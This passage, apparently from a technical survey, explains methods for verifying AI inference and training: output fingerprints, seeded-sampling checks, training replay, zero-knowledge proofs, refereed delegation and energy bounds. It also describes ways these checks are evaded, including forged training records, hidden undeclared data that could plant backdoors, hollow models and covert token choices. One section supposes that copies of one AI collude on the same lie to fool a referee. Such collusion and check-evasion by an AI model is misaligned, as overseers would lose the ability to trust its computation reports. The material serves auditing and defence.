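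More sampling can't catch this prover, because every one of its steps is within the tolerance. Real tolerances are much smaller relative to the numbers, but a language model has dozens of layers with thousands of values in each, and the prover can slightly change any of them. The verifier needs to know how much a prover can change the output while staying within the tolerance. Experiments with particular kinds of cheating provide only part of the answer.

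#### Fingerprints of internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a tolerance test for checking companies that run language models for customers. Such a company might secretly lower the numerical precision or add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers by magnitude, with their positions, from the output of the model's last hidden layer. Large numbers are less affected by reordering the additions than small ones, which are more likely to result from two big numbers cancelling, like the 0 and the 1 in the three-number sum.

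The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 points, using arithmetic modulo a chosen number, and stores its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, whereas storing the whole last layer of Llama 3.1 8B for the same 32 tokens would take about 262 kilobytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the model, finds its own 128 largest numbers, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the provider's values. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the others differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8. A bf16 mantissa has 128 levels, so an average difference of 10 units is between 4% and 8% of the number's value.

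The tests gave a clear separation:

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type, number of GPUs or attention software | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| The model itself | at least 125 |

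Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in some of the same honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. They expect slight fine-tuning and small changes to prompts to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold failed to detect quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time.

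The method adds little work for the provider. In a comparison that used Llama-2-13B, it added about 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds. Checking an answer is faster than writing it because a model writes one token at a time and must fetch its weights from memory for each one, whereas a verifier can process the whole text at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained with help from untrusted machines, reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster. Checking an answer still takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, so the verifier saves arithmetic only by checking a sample of the answers.

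A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint shows only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider can have a small model write an answer, then run that answer through the advertised model to produce a valid fingerprint, even if the advertised model would have chosen different words. This is faster than having the advertised model write the answer, for the same reason that checking is faster.

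#### Checking sampled text with a fixed seed

To check the choice of tokens, the verifier has to repeat the random selection. A language model gives every possible token a score, and servers usually choose among them with some randomness. Many add random noise to each score and pick the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature controls the size of the noise. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise exactly.

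Suppose three tokens have scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, and the seed adds noise of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The totals are 5.1, 5.4 and 2.3, so an honest server outputs the second token. If the provider claims the first token, the verifier finds a gap of 0.3 between the highest total and the claimed token's total. If it claims the third, the gap is 3.1. When rounding moves scores by no more than a hundredth, it can't explain either gap. But if the two highest totals were 5.401 and 5.399, the verifier couldn't tell which token an honest server would have chosen.

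This gap is the score used in Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest. The provider does no extra work because the generated text serves as the evidence.

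The tests covered three models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. They measured how well the scores separated honest batches from faulty ones when at most 1% of honest batches raised a false alarm. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's memory of earlier tokens typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Small changes take that much text to detect because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time.

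For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, counting two types of GPU as honest widened the range of innocent variation so much that the standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored detection, as did using the same hardware on both sides. With this model, one common piece of software differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit compression did, and the researchers left that software out of the honest group. The line between honest variation and cheating is therefore partly the auditor's choice.

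Karvonen and colleagues also offer Activation-DiFR for auditors who need an answer from fewer tokens. It compresses a layer's values into a few random combinations, and it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest test, where the provider and auditor used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32. Like TOPLOC, it can't verify how the provider chose the tokens. A cheating provider would also have to run the correct model to produce valid values, so cheating would save no computation, but a provider willing to do the extra work could still cheat.

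Token-DiFR greatly reduces a prover's freedom but doesn't eliminate it. If an honest answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 20 places where rounding could decide between two or three tokens, a prover that controls those choices can hide roughly 20 to 30 bits in the answer. A single choice might be enough to turn a borderline "yes" into a "no". Token-DiFR also averages the gaps, which dilutes a single blatant substitution, and it caps extreme gaps so that rare outliers don't dominate. An auditor who fears one planted word should therefore flag any large individual gap as well as a high average.

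The seed has to be fixed before the provider knows what text it will produce. Otherwise the provider can try seeds in private until one gives the answer it wants, much as a prover can retry a commitment when nobody chooses the positions. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use these methods if a company keeps the weights secret, though the company can use them to check its own servers.

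### Replaying training from checkpoints

Training a large model is a much longer computation, with many thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the model's performance on them. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can resume after a failure. A verifier can use these checkpoints as a coarse trace. It starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

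In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed re-running parts of the training so that developers could prove they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The developer records the checkpoints, the training settings, and the order and hashes of the data. The verifier then re-runs a segment of the training from one checkpoint to the next. Repeated training never gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments with the largest changes in the weights. Jia and colleagues defined a spoof as a false record that takes less computation to produce than honest training, and argued from experiments that such spoofs were hard to make.

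Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that an attacker could reliably pass the test with a small fraction of the computation that honest training requires. The verifier has to set a tolerance that accepts every honest segment and rejects every invalid one, but nobody has a good enough theory of how rounding noise affects training to do this. Predictable rules for choosing segments also let an attacker influence which ones the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require progress on open problems in learning theory.

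Some later work has the weaker goal of making cheating unprofitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes this approach and reports that verification took 6.1% of the training time on two small image-recognition tasks. Like the payment schemes for distributed computing, it is better suited to provers who want a reward than to provers who want a particular model.

#### Tying a model to its data

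Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aimed for a stronger guarantee in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. An auditor may want to know whether a company trained its model on, say, examples of computer exploits, and a company hiding such data might use more computation than honest training requires. Their "proof-of-training-data" therefore has to resist any computationally feasible forgery. The record must be faithful, so that training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, so that the prover can't find a second dataset that leads to the same model.

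For uniqueness, the prover hashes every training example, combines the hashes, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order. A forger therefore can't predict what the weights will be when each example comes up, so it can't design examples that push them towards a chosen target. The prover may add a 32-bit number of its own to run several experiments, which lets it choose among about four billion orders but not design one.

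To check faithfulness, the verifier can retrain a segment and divide the distance between its result and the recorded checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the two results are half a unit apart, the error is 5%. Retraining every segment takes too much computation, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs less, and found that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. They measured this by subtracting the model's error on a given training example from its average error on examples held out of training. The difference tends to peak at the checkpoint right after the segment containing that example, and then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint follows from its declared data by running the model on a small sample of that data.

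The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, which divided the run into 18 segments. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% of the computation used in training. This test exposed invented checkpoints, and a related test detected segments where training had skipped even a small share of the declared data. Retraining a single segment would take another 5.6% of the training computation.

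The memory test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In the experiments, adding 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more data consisting of computer code, produced an unusually large change in the weights. Retraining the segment then confirmed the problem. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest addition of data to a few segments and small direct changes to the weights. Either might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

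The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The training data don't exist until the model produces them, so the prover can't fix the order of the whole dataset at the start. This gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. *INTELLECT-2* partly fills it with TOPLOC and other checks on the attempts that untrusted machines generate. In principle, a verifier could check the attempts with methods for verifying generated text and check the weight updates by replaying them, but it would also have to rule out attempts that someone chose to steer the weights.

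### Constraints that make replay meaningful

Baker and colleagues extend the idea from training to other kinds of work. Re-running random parts of a job shows that the declared program gives the declared results, but a prover that didn't do the job as declared could still construct a record that reproduces. They therefore combine partial re-execution with constraints that make such a record hard to construct.

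One constraint on spoofing is the verifiably random data order from proof-of-training-data, together with random initial weights. Another is a limit on the computation available for making spoofs. If the verifier has accounted for all the prover's machines, the prover can use at most the computation that the declared job would have taken. The verifier then only has to rule out forgeries that take no more work than the honest job. If the LessWrong claim that a fake record takes a multiple of the honest work is correct, the prover wouldn't have enough computation to make one. The failures of proof-of-learning show that this isn't true of training records in general, so the limit on computation isn't enough by itself. The limit also assumes that the prover didn't prepare the spoof earlier or on machines the verifier hadn't accounted for.

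A third constraint is that any model serving users on a large scale must have a declared training history. Otherwise, a prover could design a model whose outputs it can predict without running the model, declare a large amount of work, and use the machines for something else. With a declared history, the verifier can apply the checks on training to the prover's account of where the weights came from.

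In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips themselves occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory as further evidence. The developer would have to produce a training record that explains each copy. A forged record would then have to match these copies as well as the developer's own checkpoints.

The verifier must also inspect the program. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file. Every re-run would then reproduce the declared checkpoints exactly. They suggest requiring the code to be structured like real training, with the verifier supplying the parts that connect the prover's functions.

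#### Showing that the segments join

A training record can still be false even if every segment the verifier replays is valid. Suppose a company trains one model only on harmless data, and another on forbidden data in the first half of the run and harmless data in the second. It then reports the first half of the first run followed by the second half of the second run. Every segment reproduces except the one containing the jump from one model to the other.

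Random sampling would probably miss the jump, as it would any single false step, but some tests take so little compute that the verifier can apply them to every segment. Each segment must start from exactly the checkpoint where the previous one ended. A single entry in a Merkle tree can serve as both, so the prover can't show one version at the end of a segment and another at the start of the next. The jump must then occur inside a segment, where it usually causes a large change in the weights because the two sets are unrelated. In the GPT-2 experiments, it appeared as a sudden spike in the size of the weight changes.

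A forger can hide the spike by inserting invented checkpoints that move gradually from one model to the other. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the invented checkpoints failed the memory test because they showed no sign of having just learned their declared data. The memory test also exposes a jump made without invented checkpoints, because a real model retains some trace of data from several segments back, and that trace suddenly disappears after the jump. A forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on its declared data to imitate recent learning, but Choi and colleagues expect this to produce another suspicious movement in the weights.

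The verifier uses these tests to pick a suspicious segment, then retrains it to confirm the suspicion. For a very large model, even one segment may be too much for the verifier's machines. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could retrain that segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would apply the same tests to the new checkpoints, pick a suspicious stretch, and repeat the process until the remaining piece is small enough for it to run.

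## Replacing re-runs with mathematical proofs or a dispute between two provers

Replaying sampled steps has two weaknesses. The verifier needs machines that can repeat a whole step, and if the prover falsified only one step in a million, the sample will almost certainly miss it. Instead, the prover can supply a mathematical proof that fails if any part of the computation is wrong, or two provers can run the same computation and let a referee with little computing power settle any disagreement.

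### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network, and checking a product can take far less work than calculating it. The loan network can handle both applicants at once if the columns of a matrix B hold their incomes and debts. Multiplying the first matrix of weights, A, by B gives C, whose columns are the two applicants' values after the first matrix:

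```
A = | 2   1 |      B = | 1   3 |      C = |  4   7 |
    | 1  -1 |          | 2   1 |          | -1   2 |
```

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that needs only a random list of numbers, r. The verifier tests whether A(Br) = Cr. Suppose r is (5, 2). Then Br is (1×5 + 3×2, 2×5 + 1×2) = (11, 12), and A(Br) is (2×11 + 12, 11 − 12) = (34, −1). Cr is (4×5 + 7×2, −1×5 + 2×2) = (34, −1), so the product passes. If the prover had recorded 3 instead of −1 in C, the second number in Cr would be 3×5 + 2×2 = 19 instead of −1, and the check would fail.

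The prover must commit to C before the verifier draws r. A prover who knew that r was (5, 2) could replace C's second row with (1, −3), which also gives −1 when multiplied by r.

Suppose the verifier works modulo a prime *p*, keeping only remainders after division by *p*, and draws each entry of r uniformly from 0 to *p* − 1. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is less than one in 10^18 for a prime near 2^61. This is because some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number *d*, and the check misses the error only if that row times r gives zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the entry that multiplies *d* gives zero. The prime must exceed the range of the numbers in the product, so that different values can't leave the same remainder.

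This bound is the same whether C has one false number among 100 million, which a spot check would almost never find, or is wholly invented. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the multiplication takes about 2 × 10^12 operations and the check about 6 × 10^8, over 3,000 times fewer. This advantage disappears if C has only one column, so a verifier does better to check the calculations for many tokens together.

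Freivalds' check needs exact arithmetic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out that it would reject honest floating-point results. Calculating A(Br) and Cr means adding numbers in different orders, so the rounding differs. They see promise in recent theoretical work on proofs that tolerate small errors, but list the problem as open. For now, the check suits models that run on whole numbers.

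### From one product to a whole network

The verifier still has to read three complete matrices for every product. The sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990, avoids most of that reading. It checks whether a long list of terms adds up to a claimed total, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. For example, the 7 in C is 2×3 + 1×1.

To check it, write the weights (2, 1) as the line 2 − *x*, which equals 2 when *x* is 0 and 1 when *x* is 1. In the same way, write the applicant's numbers (3, 1) as 3 − 2*x*. Multiplying the two lines gives g(*x*) = 6 − 7*x* + 2*x*². The protocol then runs as follows:

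1. The prover claims that the total is 7 and sends g.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 1 = 7.
3. The verifier draws a random *x*, say 5, and checks that g(5), which is 21, equals the product of the two lines at that point, (2 − 5) × (3 − 10) = 21.

To claim a total of 8, a prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 6 − 6*x* + 2*x*², which gives 6 at 0 and 2 at 1. At 5 it gives 26, and the verifier rejects it. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at at most two points, so the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 2/*p*.

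For a longer sum, the two sides number the terms in binary and give each binary digit its own variable. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that every round halves the problem, so a sum of 2^*n* terms takes *n* rounds. A billion terms take 30 rounds, and with the same prime a false total passes with probability below one in 10^16.

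At the end of the sum-check, the verifier needs the value of each factor at one random point, and computing those values directly would mean reading all the data. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to avoid this when the data come from an earlier layer of the computation. The prover proves the needed value with another sum-check on that layer, and this repeats from the output back to the input, which the verifier already has.

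Rules such as replacing negative numbers with zero are hard to express as sums. Current systems put every valid pair of input and output, such as (−1, 0) and (2, 2), in a table that the prover can't change. The prover then shows that each pair in its computation appears in the table.

### What the guarantee assumes

The 2008 protocol is an interactive proof whose guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, which is valuable when the prover may be far more capable than the verifier. The protocol requires only random numbers that the prover can't predict and a computation with a regular, layered structure. But the network's weights count as part of the input, so the verifier would have to read billions of them.

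Practical systems avoid this by having the prover commit to the weights and then prove the required value from the commitment. The guarantee then depends on the prover being unable to break the commitment. Some commitments rely on hash functions and others on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve commitments. Some elliptic-curve schemes also need a one-time setup with secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

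A succinct proof (SNARK) also removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover gets each random challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. But this also lets a dishonest prover retry in private, as it could when the Merkle root chose the positions for a spot check. With a prime near 2^61, a forger might succeed within about 4 × 10^16 attempts, which a large data centre could perhaps manage. Systems that work without a live verifier therefore draw their challenges from a much larger range, in some cases about 2^256 numbers.

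Many succinct proofs are also zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing about the secret data except that the claim is true. A company can prove that the model it committed to gave an answer without showing the weights.

The LessWrong claim about fakes is therefore an understatement for succinct proofs. Forging one takes so many attempts that no energy supply would be enough, unless the forger finds a flaw in the cryptography or the software. But an honest prover also has to do a large multiple of the declared work.

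### What a proof of inference costs

When zkLLM appeared in 2024, it could prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over a 2,048-token text in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems have reduced the work in different ways. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, report speedups of nearly 279 and 185 times over two systems from 2024. The system that Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe proves a whole generated text at once, so the prover doesn't have to prove the growing text again for every new token. Xia and colleagues collected the figures that the developers reported:

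| System | Model | Proving speed | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
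| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

Xia and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, numerical precision and text length. Attestable's figure, in the last row, implies about 50 times less GPU time per token and per weight than zkLLM's, though on a newer chip. It comes from the company's own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the launch, points out that the company labels the benchmarks as alpha results. As of 12 August, nobody outside the company could re-run them. Outsiders couldn't review the security either, because the company hadn't said which proof system it used.

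Checking the proofs is fast. DeepProve's take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify, according to its developers. Proof sizes vary more. They are under 200 kilobytes for zkLLM and 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes for Attestable, and Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 18 megabytes for DeepProve on the Gemma model.

Xia and colleagues also ran several provers themselves. The public version of zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove a single layer of a 7-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long as running the layer normally on the same GPU. For 1,024 tokens, the ratio was 341. At the 2,048-token rate, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

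At that rate, a company proving every answer as it went along would need about 250 GPUs making proofs for each GPU answering customers. If the proofs ran behind the same energy meter, they would also weaken the LessWrong scheme's energy check, because a hidden computation as large as all the declared work would raise the reading by only about 0.4%.

The provider can reduce the computation by committing to every answer and proving only a random few. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 25% to 34% to the computation at the measured ratios. Each proof covers every operation behind its answer, so it rules out even a single false value, but the other 999 answers have no proof. A provider that falsified one answer in a million would still usually escape detection. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach, which they call "commit first, prove later". *A system overview for near-term,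 low-trust AI compute verification* also uses random sampling, but its tentative plan is to repeat the sampled work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" in case they mature.

### Why proving takes so much more work than computing

Engineers design AI chips for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems use exact remainders modulo a prime that is often about 256 bits long. A chip needs many small operations to multiply two such remainders. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia and colleagues report that a prover called VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model. VeriLoRA fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because it handles one layer at a time. The prover must then commit to much of this data and later prove individual values from it.

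Xia and colleagues expected those commitments to dominate the proving time, but their measurements were mixed. For VeriLoRA, proving values from the commitments took 47% of the time on short texts and 26% on texts of 2,048 tokens. Proving values from the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the same work for intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. For zkLLM on long texts, redoing the model's own calculations in the proof system's arithmetic took the largest share of the time, 44%.

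It's therefore hard to speed up proving by improving only one part. One project that Xia and colleagues reviewed made sum-check almost eight times faster on a GPU, but the whole proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues also made four engineering changes to zkLLM, which sped up some steps and slowed others, and the total proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. A proof can also fail for lack of memory. The proof of a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte card, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

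The most promising change may be to make models run on whole numbers that the proof system can use directly. The prover would then get the intermediate values from the ordinary run instead of recalculating them. Nobody yet knows whether such number formats preserve accuracy in training.

### A valid proof can describe a hollow model

In a 2026 paper, Gong, Liu and Li describe a way to cheat despite a proof of inference, which they call the Hollow-LLM attack. According to Xia and colleagues' summary, a provider can keep a model's layout and number of weights but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the declared network does produce that output. In *Verifiable AI*, a page about this research, Li concludes that designers of such systems need stronger threat models that allow for a more resourceful cheat.

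This matters for compute accounting because calculating a network's work from the sizes of its matrices assumes that the prover has no shortcut. Adding a million zero weights to the loan network would raise its declared work by about two million operations per applicant without changing any decisions. A prover could skip those operations, use the machine for something else, and still pass.

The prover's statement must therefore identify the weights as well as the layout. The prover must show that the answer came from the network with a particular Merkle root, not just from some network with seven billion weights, and the verifier needs an independent reason to accept that root. Auditors might have tested the model under the same root, or the root might belong to the last checkpoint of a verified training run. Baker and colleagues proposed requiring a declared training history for every widely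 used model, which would help here. Even an honestly trained network may contain weights that contribute little, so an auditor who counts operations should estimate the work the best known method would need, rather than the work implied by the layout.

Software can also leave the weights out of the statement by mistake. Xia and colleagues tested the public version of zkLLM and found that its code didn't tie the values of the weights to the statement, and a proof still passed after they altered the weights.

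### Proving how a model was trained

For every step, a proof of training has to cover the pass through the network, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the update. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites a 2024 system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

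VeriLoRA reduces the work by proving only a common form of fine-tuning, which leaves the large model fixed and trains a few small added matrices. VeriLoRA reports 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues measured 38 to 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model, 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

*zkLLMPoT* checks a model's performance instead of its training steps. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses inputs, and the developer proves that the checkpoint performs as claimed on them. The amount of proving work doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model, the prototype took 131 seconds to produce a proof and less than half a second to verify it. Such a proof can show that a model has a certain ability, but not which data the developer trained it on or how much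 computation the training took.

#### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that auditors could verify the training of the largest models with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. This is a virtual machine that also produces a succinct proof that it ran its programs correctly. The training itself takes place outside, on ordinary GPUs, and the zkVM only runs a small public program that checks parts of the record. The scheme works like this:

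1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training procedure and the Merkle roots of the data and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete training step on them.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of values per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain.
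4. A device on the network cables records hashes of what the machines send to one another.
5. The auditor picks a step, a table and some random entries. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and gives the resulting values to the zkVM.
6. The zkVM checks those values against the published roots and the network record, recalculates the chosen entries, and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

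Without the network device, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened, because every other commitment comes from the developer. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the device. The device can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

The zkVM imitates the rounding of GPU arithmetic, so the proof covers the computation that the GPUs performed rather than a whole-number copy of it. But this rules out Freivalds' check, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues return to sampling. With 4,605 random entries per matrix product, they catch a deviation that affects at least 1% of the entries with probability 1 − 10^−20. A table with 2,048 rows of 16,384 numbers has about 34 million entries, so the chance of catching a single false one is about 0.014%. The succinct proof keeps the model secret and the evidence compact, but it still checks only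 a sample of the entries for errors.

The scheme also keeps a running count of operations, which could be used to enforce a legal limit on training compute. The count covers only the steps that the developer put in the chain, so it can't reveal a second training run that was left out.

Only some of the figures come from tests:

| | Small-scale test | Projection for a model with 405 billion weights |
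|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% overhead (7 billion weights, 8 GPUs) | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 1.6–3.3% overhead, plus 0.2% for reading memory | 0.5–1.5% |
| Total overhead for the developer | Not tested | About 2–10% |
| Proof of one full training step | Not tested | 2.6 × 10^13 constraints |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, where constraints are the elementary equations that a proof has to satisfy. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours to prove one full step. They expect auditors to request few enough proofs to keep all the proving below 1% of the training budget.

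The projection for repeatable training uses the result from eight GPUs unchanged, although it is based on Llama 3.1, whose developers used 16,384. Large runs often split individual matrix products across several GPUs, and the available settings for making that repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The hashing estimate assumes a better program than the one tested. For comparison, a fine-tuning system described by Xia and colleagues, which also commits to intermediate values, had a measured overhead of 11% to 36%.

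The proof side has a larger gap, because nobody has proved the backward part of training, which calculates the changes to the weights, for a complete language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign it. They estimate that a usable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The basic scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models. Hardware faults are another complication, because the team expects at least a hundred silent errors in a run of this size, and a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

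The title's claim that such verification "is possible" is therefore stronger than the evidence. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title that includes the phrase "proposals and challenges".

### Settling a dispute between two provers

Refereed delegation needs no elaborate proof. It goes back to work by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, and Woodcock and colleagues describe its main assumption: at least one prover is honest, though the referee doesn't know which. Both provers run the same program on the same input. If their answers match, the referee accepts. If not, the referee looks for the point where their computations diverged:

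1. Each prover hashes the complete state of its computation after every step. The two agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.
2. The referee asks both for the hash at the midpoint.
3. If the hashes match, the first disagreement lies in the second half. If they differ, the referee searches the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the interval until it finds two neighbouring states, with agreement on the earlier one and disagreement on the later one.
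5. A prover reveals the data that this single step needs, the referee checks them against the agreed hash, and then carries out the step.

The loan example shows how this catches a single false step. For the first applicant, the honest prover's states are (1, 2), (4, −1), (4, 0) and (4, 8). The dishonest prover reports (1, 2), (4, −1), (4, 4) and (16, 4). The referee asks both provers for the second state, and they agree. It then asks for the third, and they disagree. The referee replaces the negative number in (4, −1) with zero and gets (4, 0), so it knows which prover cheated.

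The dishonest prover can't avoid detection by lying about the midpoints. Throughout the search, the referee has one state on which both provers agree and a later one on which they disagree. The earlier state must be correct because the honest prover confirmed it. When only one step remains between the two states, the referee can check which prover computed that step correctly.

A dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, and a dispute over a trillion steps takes about 40. With 32-byte hashes, the two provers together send less than 2 kilobytes of hashes in 30 rounds. If a single step is a matrix product too large for the referee to check directly, the referee can keep halving inside that product down to one multiplication, or use Freivalds' check if the arithmetic is exact. The provers need reproducible arithmetic in any case, since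 otherwise their first disagreement might come from rounding rather than cheating.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a protocol of this kind alongside their path-sampling test. Two servers run the same model, and if their outputs differ, the referee finds the correct one in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the model's size. Unlike the path test, the protocol doesn't depend on two models having sufficiently different traces. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum already use the same method to settle disputes about off-chain computations. Verde, which researchers at the company Gensyn published in 2025, applies refereed delegation to machine-learning programs.

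Two provers do about twice the declared work plus some hashing, compared with several hundred times the declared work for the proofs that Xia and colleagues measured. But a succinct proof can convince anyone who checks it later, whereas the result of refereed delegation is convincing only to someone who accepts that one of the provers was honest.

### When both provers are copies of the same AI

If both provers give the same false answer, the referee sees no dispute and checks nothing. Shared faults are a problem for any kind of replication, and copies of one AI are an extreme case. If each copy controls the software that runs the job and reports the result, the copies may well choose the same lie without communicating, because they have the same weights and receive the same input.

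Adding more copies doesn't help. If five unrelated provers each have a one in ten chance of being dishonest, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000, but it stays at one in ten if they are copies with shared aims. A reward for exposing the other prover might persuade a rival company to do it, but it gives a copy no reason to if both copies want the false answer to be accepted.

An honest prover here is one that runs the declared program faithfully, even if that program is a deceptive AI. Two reliable machines that run the same deceptive model will agree on its deceptive output, and the referee will correctly conclude that the model produced it. The assumption of honesty fails only when the AI can interfere with the machines' records or reports, for instance because it wrote the software that runs them. A debate in which two AIs argue about what an answer means is a different kind of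 dispute, because no single step settles it.

At least one prover therefore has to be a machine that the AI can't influence. This machine needs enough computing capacity to run the job, though it doesn't need to be intelligent. The verifier usually lacks that capacity. It could use a small trusted machine to recompute a random share of the answers the provers agree on, but then the limits of sampling would apply again.

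Rival organisations could also run the two provers, each with its own machines and software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly calls for repeating computations on several different trusted machines. Different hardware makes a shared fault or backdoor less likely, but identical bits are harder to get from honest runs. Routines that give the same results on different chips would let the referee use varied machines and still treat every mismatch as a real dispute.

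## Bounding the total computation from the energy used

The LessWrong proposal includes an energy meter because neither a succinct proof nor a second prover rules out hidden computation. Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy used limits the number of operations.

The verifier divides the energy available for computation by the minimum energy per operation. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts for an hour, and the verifier knows that it uses at least 60 watts just to stay on and at least 0.51 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for each operation. That leaves at most 240 watts for computation, or 864,000 joules over the hour, which is enough for at most 1.7 × 10^18 operations, whatever program the prover ran.

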